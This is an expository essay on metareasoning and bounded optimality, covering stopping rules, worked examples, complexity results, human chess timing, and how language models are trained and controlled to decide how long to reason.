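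In a particular case, the best policy can keep an agent thinking even after the cost exceeds what the decision was worth. Suppose an agent can choose an option that succeeds half the time or a second option whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. A success is worth 1, and the agent can simulate the second option at a cost of 0.005 per simulation. After nine successes and nine failures, the simulations have cost 0.09, more than the 1/12 (about 0.083) that perfect knowledge would have been worth at the start. Yet the agent's beliefs are the same as before it began, so if a simulation was worth running then, another is worth running now. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out for any length of time, though long runs are increasingly unlikely and the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

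Which computation an agent should do also depends on options that the computation gives no information about. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one gamble pays −1.5 or 1.5 and another pays 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chances. Finding out what either gamble will pay costs the agent 0.2. If it also has a safe option worth 0, it should investigate the first gamble, because nothing it could learn about the second would immediately change its choice. If the safe option is worth 1, it should start with the second. An agent therefore can't give each computation a fixed score and always pick the highest.

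Metareasoning differs from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever they pay. Many Go programs used methods designed for bandits to decide which moves to simulate. But a simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win, so a program can safely examine moves that look poor. Bandit methods examine these moves too little, and they have no rule for when to stop.

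### A case where the one-step rule stops too soon

Callaway and colleagues use a simple prediction problem that one can work out by hand. An agent has to predict whether a share price will go up or down. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before deciding, it can buy samples at a cost of c each, and each one points up or down with the same unknown probability as the event itself. At first, the agent considers every value of that probability equally likely. After u samples that point up and d that point down, the chance that the price will go up is

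(u + 1) / (u + d + 2)

The expected reward for stopping is the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong.

| Samples so far | Chance of being right | Expected reward for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two that agree | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two that disagree | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two that disagree, then a third | 3/5 | 1/5 |

1. The first sample raises the expected reward from 0 to 1/3, so its value is 1/3 − c. If c is less than 1/3, the agent should buy it.
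2. A second sample agrees with the first with probability 2/3, which brings the expected reward to 1/2. Otherwise it disagrees, and the expected reward falls to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is what the agent has already. By itself, the second sample is worth −c.
3. The one-step rule therefore stops after one sample, however cheap the samples are.
4. Suppose the agent instead buys a second sample, and a third only if the first two disagree. They disagree with probability 1/3, and the third sample then raises the expected reward from 0 to 1/5. The plan adds 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15.
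5. The agent always buys the second sample and buys the third one time in three, so the plan costs 4c/3 on average. It is worth more than that if c is below 1/20.

Stopping after the first sample was a mistake if samples cost less than 0.05. The second sample can't reverse the prediction, but it can produce a tie, which would make a third sample valuable. The one-step rule doesn't account for the value of that third sample.

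The mistake gets worse as the penalty per sample, c, gets smaller. At c = 0.001, the one-step rule nets about 0.332, while an agent that always took 19 samples and went with the majority would net about 0.457 without any metareasoning.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Whenever it calls for another computation, the best policy also computes. They also show that stopping is optimal if the rule calls for stopping now and in every state that further computation could lead to. In the prediction problem with a small penalty per sample, that condition fails after the first sample, because a second sample could produce a tie, and the rule would then call for a third.

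### Looking further ahead

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy, which can plan any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all concern the same option. This assumption splits one large problem into a small one for each option. On choices among 25 options, the blinkered policy did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the decision.

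In a simple problem with one uncertain option and one known one, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the amount each simulation subtracts from the agent's reward. For c = 0.001, the limit is 247. Computing this policy takes time proportional to 1/c², so it takes a hundred times as long when c is ten times smaller. Hay and colleagues recommend computing it mainly when c is large or the decision is critical.

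They also built a rougher rule into Pachi, a strong Go program, for games on a 9×9 board. The modified program stopped simulating when the next simulation was worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later in the game. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary version. The advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few and saving them gained little when there were plenty. The rule applied only to the first move of each simulation and left later moves to a bandit method, because simulations deeper in the tree are used to improve an estimate rather than to choose which move to play.

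### Learning when to stop

Callaway and colleagues had the agent learn the value of a computation. They reasoned that the benefit of computing and then continuing well must lie somewhere between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the benefit of a single computation, as in the one-step rule. The upper one is the benefit of perfect information. Their estimate is a weighted mixture:

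value = w₁ × (benefit of one step) + w₂ × (benefit of knowing everything) + w₃ × (benefit of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1, and the fourth is at least 1 because one computation may lead to others. To find good weights, a program tries out different combinations on thousands of practice problems and keeps the ones that earn most. (Some developers use similar rewards to train language models.)

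Callaway and colleagues fitted the mixture to exact values for the prediction problem. At a cost of 0.1 per sample, the fit put all the weight on the one-step benefit. This agrees with the calculation above, since one sample is enough at any cost between 0.05 and 1/3. At a cost of 0.001, most of the weight moved to perfect information. The learned rule earned at most 5.2% less than the best possible policy, and it beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy took more than one sample.

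They then tested it on a choice among two to five options, with a limit of 24 simulations.

| Method | Average net reward |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| Learned rule | 0.654 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep learning method | 0.58 |
| Always think as long as allowed | 0.20 |

The one-step rule achieves about nine-tenths of what is possible here, so its theoretical weakness reduces performance fairly little, and far less than having no stopping rule at all. The learned rule had a clearer advantage in problems that required planning several moves, where it earned 0.392 per move, compared with 0.307 for the one-step rule. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned rule came within 2% of the optimum.

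A further test included the cost of metareasoning itself. In it, a tornado is approaching, and an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. One supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and a simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20.

Looking one step ahead isn't enough here either. Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage, so leaving people there has an expected cost of 2. Evacuating costs 1, so the manager will evacuate by default. In the model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance of damage to 5%. That makes the expected cost of staying 1, the same as evacuating, so the simulation has no value by itself. A second reassuring simulation lowers the expected cost of staying to about 0.67, and the manager can leave people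 in the city.

Choosing each simulation with the learned rule took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even when Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds for it, the manager lost at most one simulation in the 24 hours, and her decisions were better than if she had divided the simulations equally among the cities. They didn't count the time spent learning the weights, because the manager can learn them long before any tornado and reuse them. They conclude that metareasoning is worthwhile when simulations take much longer than choosing between them. The method also assumes that the agent already has an exact model of its own computations.

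### How hard the exact answer is

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm studied how much computation it takes to metareason perfectly. They examined basic problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form, and found all of them intractable in the worst case.

One problem is how to divide time among several tasks. Suppose a newspaper company has trucks in three cities and five hours to improve their delivery routes. It saves the most by spending three hours on the first city's routes and two on the second's. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, where the savings come later but are larger. Finding the best division is NP-complete even if the company can predict perfectly how much each hour will save, which means that the time needed by any known method grows explosively in some cases. The problem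 becomes easy if returns always diminish. The difficulty comes from tasks that yield nothing for a while and then a lot, for which the marginal condition also fails.

Dividing effort among the options in a single decision is also hard. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites but has time to test only two. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Conitzer and Sandholm show that choosing even the first test in such problems is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when each site needs only one simple test.

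They consider their most significant result to be the one about identifying a situation with a limited number of tests. In their example, a robot reaches a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but a wrong guess would destroy it, so it should walk away unless it is certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other single test could identify the gap. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen for it to land, even though that test alone could not identify the gap. An agent that looks only one step ahead would start with the wrong test, as well as stop at the wrong time. In general this problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

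Worst-case results like these don't mean that a typical problem is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm say that the policies decision theory recommends aren't always feasible to compute, but that this isn't an argument against metareasoning. They suggest looking for approximations and for special cases that are easy. Finally, they propose research into the regress itself, by developing "meta-metareasoning algorithms to control the meta-reasoning, etc."

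### When metareasoning costs more than the problem

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied agents that alternate between planning and acting while the world may be changing. Their example is a drone that must stay in the air while it thinks, either using energy to hold its position or letting itself drift. In their model, the agent has a planning program that it can pause at any moment. At each step, it either lets the planner run a little longer or takes the action the planner currently recommends. A state in this model combines the situation in the world with the exact internal condition of the planner.

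They prove that solving this combined problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner until it finishes. Complexity theorists consider that a modest increase, but it doesn't help the agent, because the purpose of metareasoning was to avoid running the planner until it finishes. To set up the combined problem, the agent has to know how the planner will behave at each step, and the only way to find out may be to run it. By then the agent has solved the original problem and no longer needs to decide how long to think.

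Exact metareasoning can therefore take more computation than the planning it is meant to control. The agent then has to divide its time between the two, and Lin and colleagues point out that this leads to an infinite regress of problems, each requiring more computation than the last. In the example of the ten-minute habit, the higher levels took little computation because a rough answer was enough. An agent that requires an exact answer at every level can't limit its computation this way.

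Lin and colleagues therefore approximated the value of thinking. Their program calculates it as if at most one more step of thinking were possible, but repeats the calculation at every move, so it can end up thinking for many steps. Its planner keeps an upper limit on the cost of each possible act and lowers these limits as it works. The program treats the last fall in each limit as the most that limit could fall in the next step. Thinking has some value if such falls could change which act appears to have the lowest cost. The calculation is quick because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of acts.

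The researchers tested the metareasoning program on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal through winds that help or hinder it. In the basic version, an agent that never planned would incur about ten times the total penalty of one that already knew the best route. The program did better than every simpler rule at every setting, including rules such as "plan for n steps and then go" with the best n for that setting. In another version, the penalties for thinking and acting were both about ten times as high on the starting square as elsewhere. The program thought once there, moved off, and did the rest of its thinking where the penalty was lower.

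The program gained little in a version where the wind carried the agent along while it thought, usually away from the goal. The best approach was to think for one to three steps and then go. The program often did well, but it sometimes thought for too long and drifted onto a square it had never seen. It had no record of how its estimates changed there, so it had to think again before it could judge whether thinking was worthwhile. While it did, the wind moved it to another unfamiliar square. When Lin and colleagues added a row of helpful winds along the top of the grid, the program could recover from these mistakes and did much better.

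They also tried having the program look several thinking steps ahead to keep it from stopping too soon. It performed worse because each prediction depended on the one before it, so errors accumulated.

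## Choosing the program instead of each decision

Exact control of thinking can take more computation than the thinking itself, as the work on planning under uncertainty showed. A designer can avoid this problem by comparing whole programs rather than separate deliberations. Each program runs on the same machine, thinks as much or as little as its code dictates, and earns a score for what it achieves. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected score. Their definition has three ingredients:

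- a machine M, with a finite set of programs that it can run;
- a class of environments, in which each environment E has a probability p(E);
- a value V(l, M, E), which is the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on M in environment E.

The bounded-optimal program is the l that maximises

Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

The world keeps changing while a program computes, so delay lowers V even without a separate penalty for thinking. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end would always find the best move, but it would run out of time and lose every tournament game.

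A bounded-optimal program always exists because a machine's memory can hold only finitely many different programs. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score. Choosing from a finite set avoids the problem with Mongin's series of solutions, which might never settle.

### Why the agent need not reason about its reasoning

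The best program may or may not contain metareasoning. If a metareasoning controller uses more time than it saves, a program without one scores higher. The score reflects the time spent on every level of thinking inside the program, so the agent never has to work out whether adding another level would be worthwhile. Sidney Winter worried about an optimisation that must account for the resources it uses itself. Bounded optimality avoids this circularity because the score leaves out the resources used to find the program.

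Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. Suppose it has two neural networks. The quick one takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while the slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the machine must then use the best answer it has. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result 0.

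| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Slow network only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 |

Running the quick network and then the slow one is best, and a machine that does this never estimates the value of a computation. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network on the same hardware by about 7% when six letters arrived per minute.

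One objection to I. J. Good's Type II rationality is that it aims for the best deliberation for each decision. An agent could hardly justify a deliberation it knows is not the best, but finding the best one may take an enormous amount of computation. A program that handles many decisions can be the best available even if some of its deliberations are poor.

The class of environments therefore matters a great deal. If it contains only one of Savage's bets, on a particular digit of pi, the best program prints that digit, which is no help to a designer who doesn't know it. If the bets range over trillions of digits, 8 megabytes can store only about the first 20 million. When computing a digit costs more than the prize, the best program looks up the stored digits and guesses the rest.

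### A looser standard

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. It is also very hard to prove anything general about it. Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty with the speed of algorithms, and they dealt with it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same. They call a program l asymptotically bounded-optimal if some constant k exists for which

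V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every sufficiently large n. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V\* is the worst result in environments of that complexity, and kM is the machine M made k times faster. So the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival. They speed up the machine rather than allow the program more time because a program of this kind decides for itself how long to run.

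This standard makes it possible to construct a program that works for any deadline, even one not known in advance. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and so on. If the real deadline is t seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least t seconds is designed for less than 2t. Running it and all the programs before it takes less than 4t seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes in time.

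This works if a signal marks the deadline. If there is no deadline but time costs money, the program needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian have it stop when its answer reaches an aspiration level, which they set to the quality that the best specialised program would reach. The agent can then satisfice, but someone else has to know what that level should be.

### What the designer has to pay

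Choosing the program spares the agent the regress of deciding how long to think about how long to think. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The designer has to spend time and money searching for the program.

The computation needed to find the best program depends on the problem. Searching all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes is infeasible. Forty networks give about a trillion sequences in which each network is more accurate than the last, but Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one in roughly 1.3 million steps, which is trivial for a computer. They also cite a result by John Binder that bears on less regular arrival patterns. A method that can learn about the pattern only by asking for one value at a time needs exponentially many questions in the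 worst case.

The designer must also learn how accurate each network is. Suppose every network is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and the designer's estimates of accuracy are off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>. Russell and Subramanian show that the resulting sequence then falls short of the best by at most

ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>

The second error counts twice because the designer may overrate the sequence she picks and underrate a better one. If the first error is 0.02 and the second is 0.01, she loses at most 0.04. To halve the error in her estimates, she needs about four times as many test letters, so she has to decide when more accuracy stops being worth the extra testing, which is the original question of how much to deliberate.

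The designer can usually answer this question more easily than the agent can. No letters are waiting while she works, and her effort is spread over every letter the machine later sorts, as with a standard set once for a thousand patches. So bounded optimality makes the regress much less burdensome, but it gives the designer no reason to stop searching at one point rather than another.

### How much time to reserve for control

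If a program includes a controller, someone has to decide how much time to give it. Horvitz and John Breese named this the metareasoning-partition problem in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), a paper they wrote in 1990. Time spent planning a solution is no longer available for carrying it out. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds without preparation and 100/(1 + t) seconds after t seconds of preparation. The fastest approach is to prepare for 9 seconds and execute for 10, for a total of 19. Preparing for 19 seconds would cut execution to 5 but raise the total to 24.

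One of their worked cases has the same shape as the coding agent's decision about a patch. After t seconds of computation, the net value of the result is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

where k is the speed at which the result improves and c is the cost of a second. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best t is 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best t falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

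Horvitz and Breese treat the time taken by the control calculation as a constant. With the lower penalty for delay, the calculation could take up to 5.8 seconds before it cancelled the gain over acting immediately. With the higher penalty, it would have to finish in about a quarter of a second. Metareasoning therefore has to be fastest where thinking is barely worthwhile. Treating the time as constant stops the regress, because the agent doesn't have to decide how long to spend on control. But somebody has to measure that time and choose this controller over a faster one.

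*Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (Breese and Horvitz, 2013), also from 1990, applies the idea to networks like the one in the intensive-care program. Regrouping the variables can make the later calculation much faster, but nobody knows in advance exactly how much. If there is a deadline, the program should regroup for whatever time gives it the best chance of finishing before the deadline. The paper also describes a version that checks its progress and regroups for a little longer only if this seems worthwhile.

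### When the environment is not the one the designer expected

A bounded-optimal program can still do badly in rare cases, because it is chosen for its average score. Suppose one patch in ten thousand is worth $10,000 to get right instead of the usual $100, and the coding agent can't tell which. The best fixed amount of thinking rises only from 16.1 minutes to 16.2, so on the rare patch the agent earns about $1,900 less than it would by thinking for an hour. If one patch in ten later becomes this valuable, the best fixed amount rises to 40 minutes, and the old program thinks far too little.

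Some designs lose less than others when conditions change unexpectedly. If letters start arriving within 4 seconds, a mail sorter with only the slow network sorts nothing, while one that runs the quick network first still scores 0.3. If they arrive after 6 to 10 seconds instead, the slow network alone scores 0.9 and the quick-then-slow sequence scores 0.75. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, more variable arrival times hardly affected the best sequence. They suggest that a limited agent should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

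Their guarantees for learned programs assume that the environment stays the same. They point out that an agent's own learning may change the situations it meets, and that little was known about such cases. An agent too small to hold one program that works everywhere may have to keep rewriting itself as conditions change. It must then decide how often to do so, which means it again faces a problem that had been left to the designer.

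### Thinking until something interrupts

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reject metareasoning as a theory of limited agents because of the regress. Like Conlisk, they point out that including the cost of thinking in a problem creates a new problem, which is itself costly to solve. They add that agents may still use metareasoning, but it can't explain what it means to be limited.

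In their account, the agent just tries to maximise its utility, U, until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. To an observer, its choice looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and cost, although the agent never calculated one. Before thinking, the agent would choose option x with probability Q(x), and afterwards with probability P(x). The theory describes the result as the P that maximises the "free energy", a term from physics:

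Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first part is expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved the agent from its starting point, and α sets the penalty for moving. The optimal P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)). Suppose a good patch is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the agent starts out equally likely to choose either. It then chooses the good patch 50% of the time with α = 0, 73% with α = 1, and 95% with α = 3.

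A simple search produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option at random from Q, accepts it with a probability that rises with its utility, and otherwise draws again. With α = 3, it always accepts the good patch and accepts the bad one about 5% of the time, so it needs 1.9 draws on average. Ortega and colleagues tried this on a million options and point out that the average number of draws doesn't depend on how many options there are, as long as the share of good ones stays the same.

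The agent never has to decide when to stop, so bounded optimality avoids the regress. The objection to metareasoning also has little force against it, because no one expects the agent to solve the designer's problem. But the theory assumes that α can represent every limit on the agent's thinking, and somebody still has to set α if the agent's resources are adjustable. The idea that something will interrupt the agent also fits a chess player with a clock better than a coding agent that may keep spending $2 a minute. If nothing interrupts the coding agent, it needs a reason to stop.

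### Learning which advice to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. They ask instead how an agent should learn over an endless sequence of decisions. At each step, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Their standard makes two demands:

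1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promises and rewards grows without limit.

This gives a sensible answer to a version of Savage's bet. At each step, the agent can take a sure amount x or a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. Assume the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. Following a hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises x always earns x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Following a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2 earns more than promised on average, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. To earn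 what it estimates, the agent has to bet when x is below 1/2 and take the sure amount when x is above 1/2, which it can do without a coherent probability for any particular digit.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. For every decision, the hypotheses bid in an auction, and none can bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays the reward it promised, the agent follows its advice, and the bidder receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth. Small allowances eventually let it bid again, but the total allowance paid out per decision shrinks towards zero.

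Unlike bounded optimality, this approach lets a designer build a general agent without finding the best program for its environment. But the agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can meet their standard for all hypotheses within some time limit while staying within that limit itself. Their guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the agent may make a million bad bets on pi first. And the agent can test advice only by acting on it. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for deploying a patch that deletes the shop's payment records, the agent may have to deploy the patch to learn that the prediction is wrong.

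### Whether people think for the right amount of time

An essay published by Edge suggests judging people by bounded optimality too. Psychologists call a closely related idea resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes it as treating the mind's limits as part of the problem the mind solves. A researcher works out which mental strategy would best balance good decisions against the time and effort that thinking takes, then checks whether people behave that way. In a model of memory, for example, a person uses the feeling of knowing a word to decide whether to keep searching for it.

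*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane et al., 2025) analysed 12.49 million games from the website Lichess, with 519 million moves and eleven time limits. For each position, the researchers compared the move that the chess engine Stockfish chose after looking one move ahead with the move it chose after searching to a depth of fifteen. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the second move would improve the player's chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search. The benefit was zero if both searches chose the same move.

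Under every time limit, players thought longer when thinking had a greater benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit a little more closely. Players also slowed down in positions where a deeper search might have changed the best move but didn't, which makes sense because they couldn't know the result of thinking beforehand.

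Russek and colleagues also measured how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. This loss grows faster and faster the longer a player thinks, and it is larger when little time remains. A policy that accounted for this loss would give more time to more valuable positions, but each further increase in value would add less time than the last. The players roughly followed this pattern, but they adjusted less to the clock than the policy would have, and they moved fastest at the start and end of a game. Prepared openings may explain some of the speed at the start.

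The study shows that players think longer in the right places, but not that they think for the right length of time. Economic models of rational inattention allow for mistakes in what people do but assume that people divide their attention perfectly. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2021) tested this assumption more directly on about 25 million Lichess moves by comparing the marginal benefit of thinking about a move with the marginal cost in lost time. For strong players, he could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equal. Weak players who were short of time thought too long.

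When Lichess warned players with a beep and a change in the clock's colour, they moved faster and made bigger mistakes, and weak players reacted most. Howard interprets this as a better use of time, because the players had been undervaluing their remaining seconds. Strong players have practised on thousands of games with quick results, which are good conditions for learning a stopping rule. The evidence applies much less to rare decisions or to people in unfamiliar situations. Howard's example is a driver who handles traffic lights well but may not know where to look when the car spins.

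### Economics and AI compared

Economists and AI researchers both end the series of optimisations by assigning one to somebody whose effort they don't fully count. Economists usually want to predict behaviour and can do that optimisation themselves. AI researchers have to build an agent that works, so they put much more effort into reducing the computation that control requires.

| | Economics: optimal imperfection | AI: metareasoning | AI: bounded optimality |
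|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimised | Effort on one decision | The next computation, and when to stop | The whole program |
| Who optimises | The agent in the model, at no cost | The agent, as it runs | A designer or a training process, beforehand |
| How the series is cut off | The model omits the cost of choosing the effort | Simple rules and stored tables keep control cheap | The score counts all the program's thinking |
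| What is left unjustified | Why an agent that finds the decision hard can choose its effort perfectly | Why the simple rule is good enough | How long to search for the program, and for which environments |

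## How language models are made to decide how long to think

A reasoning model produces its reasoning one token at a time, and at each step there is some probability that the next token will be the marker that ends the reasoning and begins the answer. Training sets these probabilities, and nobody writes a separate stopping rule. Like the designer in the theory of bounded optimality, training searches for a program, and the model's tendency to stop at certain points is part of the program it finds. Developers then add controls over this tendency, such as effort levels, routers and second models that monitor the reasoning.

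### Why training makes reasoning long

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. In outline:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question, each with its own reasoning and answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the tokens in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the tokens in the other attempts less likely.

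Suppose attempts of about 2,000 tokens are right 80% of the time, while attempts that go on to recheck everything take 4,000 tokens and are right 82% of the time. The longer attempts score higher on average, so training favours rechecking, even though it uses twice as many tokens for a gain of two percentage points. This matches the case in Conlisk's model where effort carries no penalty and the agent thinks without limit. Trainers cap the length of an attempt, and one that reaches the cap without an answer scores 0. But below the cap, a model that rechecks needlessly scores as well as one that doesn't, so training doesn't remove the needless rechecking.

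De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, tested a simpler training method called STaR, in which a model learns from its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. They called a question easy if the small model Phi-2 could answer it without reasoning. STaR lengthened the reasoning on easy questions for all three models, for example from 77 to 98 tokens for Mistral 7B. The average length of reasoning across the datasets still fell, so rewarding only correctness doesn't always make reasoning longer. But STaR did weaken the models' tendency to write less when a question needed less.

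### Limits and effort levels

The crudest control is a cap on the number of tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its cap as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns a truncated or empty answer, and the user pays for the reasoning anyway. So a reasoning model, unlike an anytime algorithm, may leave the user with nothing if it is interrupted. OpenAI recommends that developers new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output combined.

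Asking for brevity in the prompt is less reliable. In an early experiment, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) stated a token budget in the prompt and then lowered it. The models' reasoning got shorter at first, but a budget that was far too small, such as 10 tokens, produced longer reasoning than a reasonable budget did.

By late 2026 the leading developers all offered effort levels, which influence how much a model thinks without setting a strict limit. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five for its current Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. Effort affects tool calls and the text of the answer as well as the reasoning, and the documentation calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides how much to reason about each request within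 a level, and may answer a simple one with no reasoning even at the highest level.

OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones at any given effort level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has the same five levels as Claude. Some OpenAI models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request at any effort level. Google calls its version dynamic thinking. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three levels and defaults to medium, and Google Cloud describes levels as the control for "Gemini 3 and later models". Earlier Gemini models took a token limit instead.

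These settings don't give users full control over how much the strongest models think. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn reasoning off, and adaptive thinking is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still thought even when told to answer "directly without deliberating."

An effort level ends the regress because the user chooses the general amount of thinking and the model divides it among requests by trained habit. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* reports that this works better on Claude than a fixed token budget, though it gives no figures. The user still has to find the right level, and customers care about that choice. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model's effort setting arrived amid growing concern about AI bills.

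Anthropic advises developers to compare the levels on their own tasks, and again for each new model. It says Fable 5.2 already has most of its capability gain at high effort, and max often adds little over xhigh. Small differences are as hard to confirm here as they were for the coding agent's thinking time. Telling a 90% success rate from 92% takes about 1,600 tasks at each level. Developers who choose a level face the problem that bounded optimality leaves to the designer.

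### Routers

A router reads the question and sends it either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. ChatGPT used a router when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* quotes OpenAI's plan to keep the router for GPT-5.1, so that most users would not need to choose a model. The fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, could also decide for itself when to think before answering.

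OpenAI has since moved part of the decision from a program back to the user. It withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan, who then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could still switch from Instant to longer reasoning on complex requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Paying users now set the amount of thinking with a slider, and free users can press a button for harder questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Business customers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

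A router's main weakness is that it decides before any reasoning has taken place. Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best way to use computation on a mathematics problem depends on how difficult the problem is, and much later work builds on this result. But difficulty is hard to judge from the question alone. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, tested one plausible sign. They expected longer reasoning to help more on probability questions where the evidence gave little information about the conclusion. They found no reliable difference in any of 15 comparisons, although the margins of error were wide enough that a sizeable difference could have been missed.

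A router can do better if it has records of how different models performed on similar questions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) introduces CRATER, a statistical model that predicts how likely a given language model is to answer a given question correctly within any number of tokens. A router used these predictions to choose both the model and its token budget. At hypothetical prices, it cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong alternative, but answered 96.4% of questions correctly within the budget, compared with 97.3% for the alternative. The saving depends on the assumed prices, and whether it justifies nearly one extra failure per hundred questions depends on the value of a correct answer, which the router can't determine.

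### Putting a price on length during training

A trainer can give the model a reason to stop by subtracting a price for each token from the reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − c × tokens

If the penalty per token, c, is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens reduce the score by 0.01, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point. This is Baumol and Quandt's marginal condition, and the trainer enforces it so the model doesn't have to calculate anything. The penalty also applies to any sentences the model writes about whether to continue, so it covers every level of thinking that the model writes out, much as the score in bounded optimality does.

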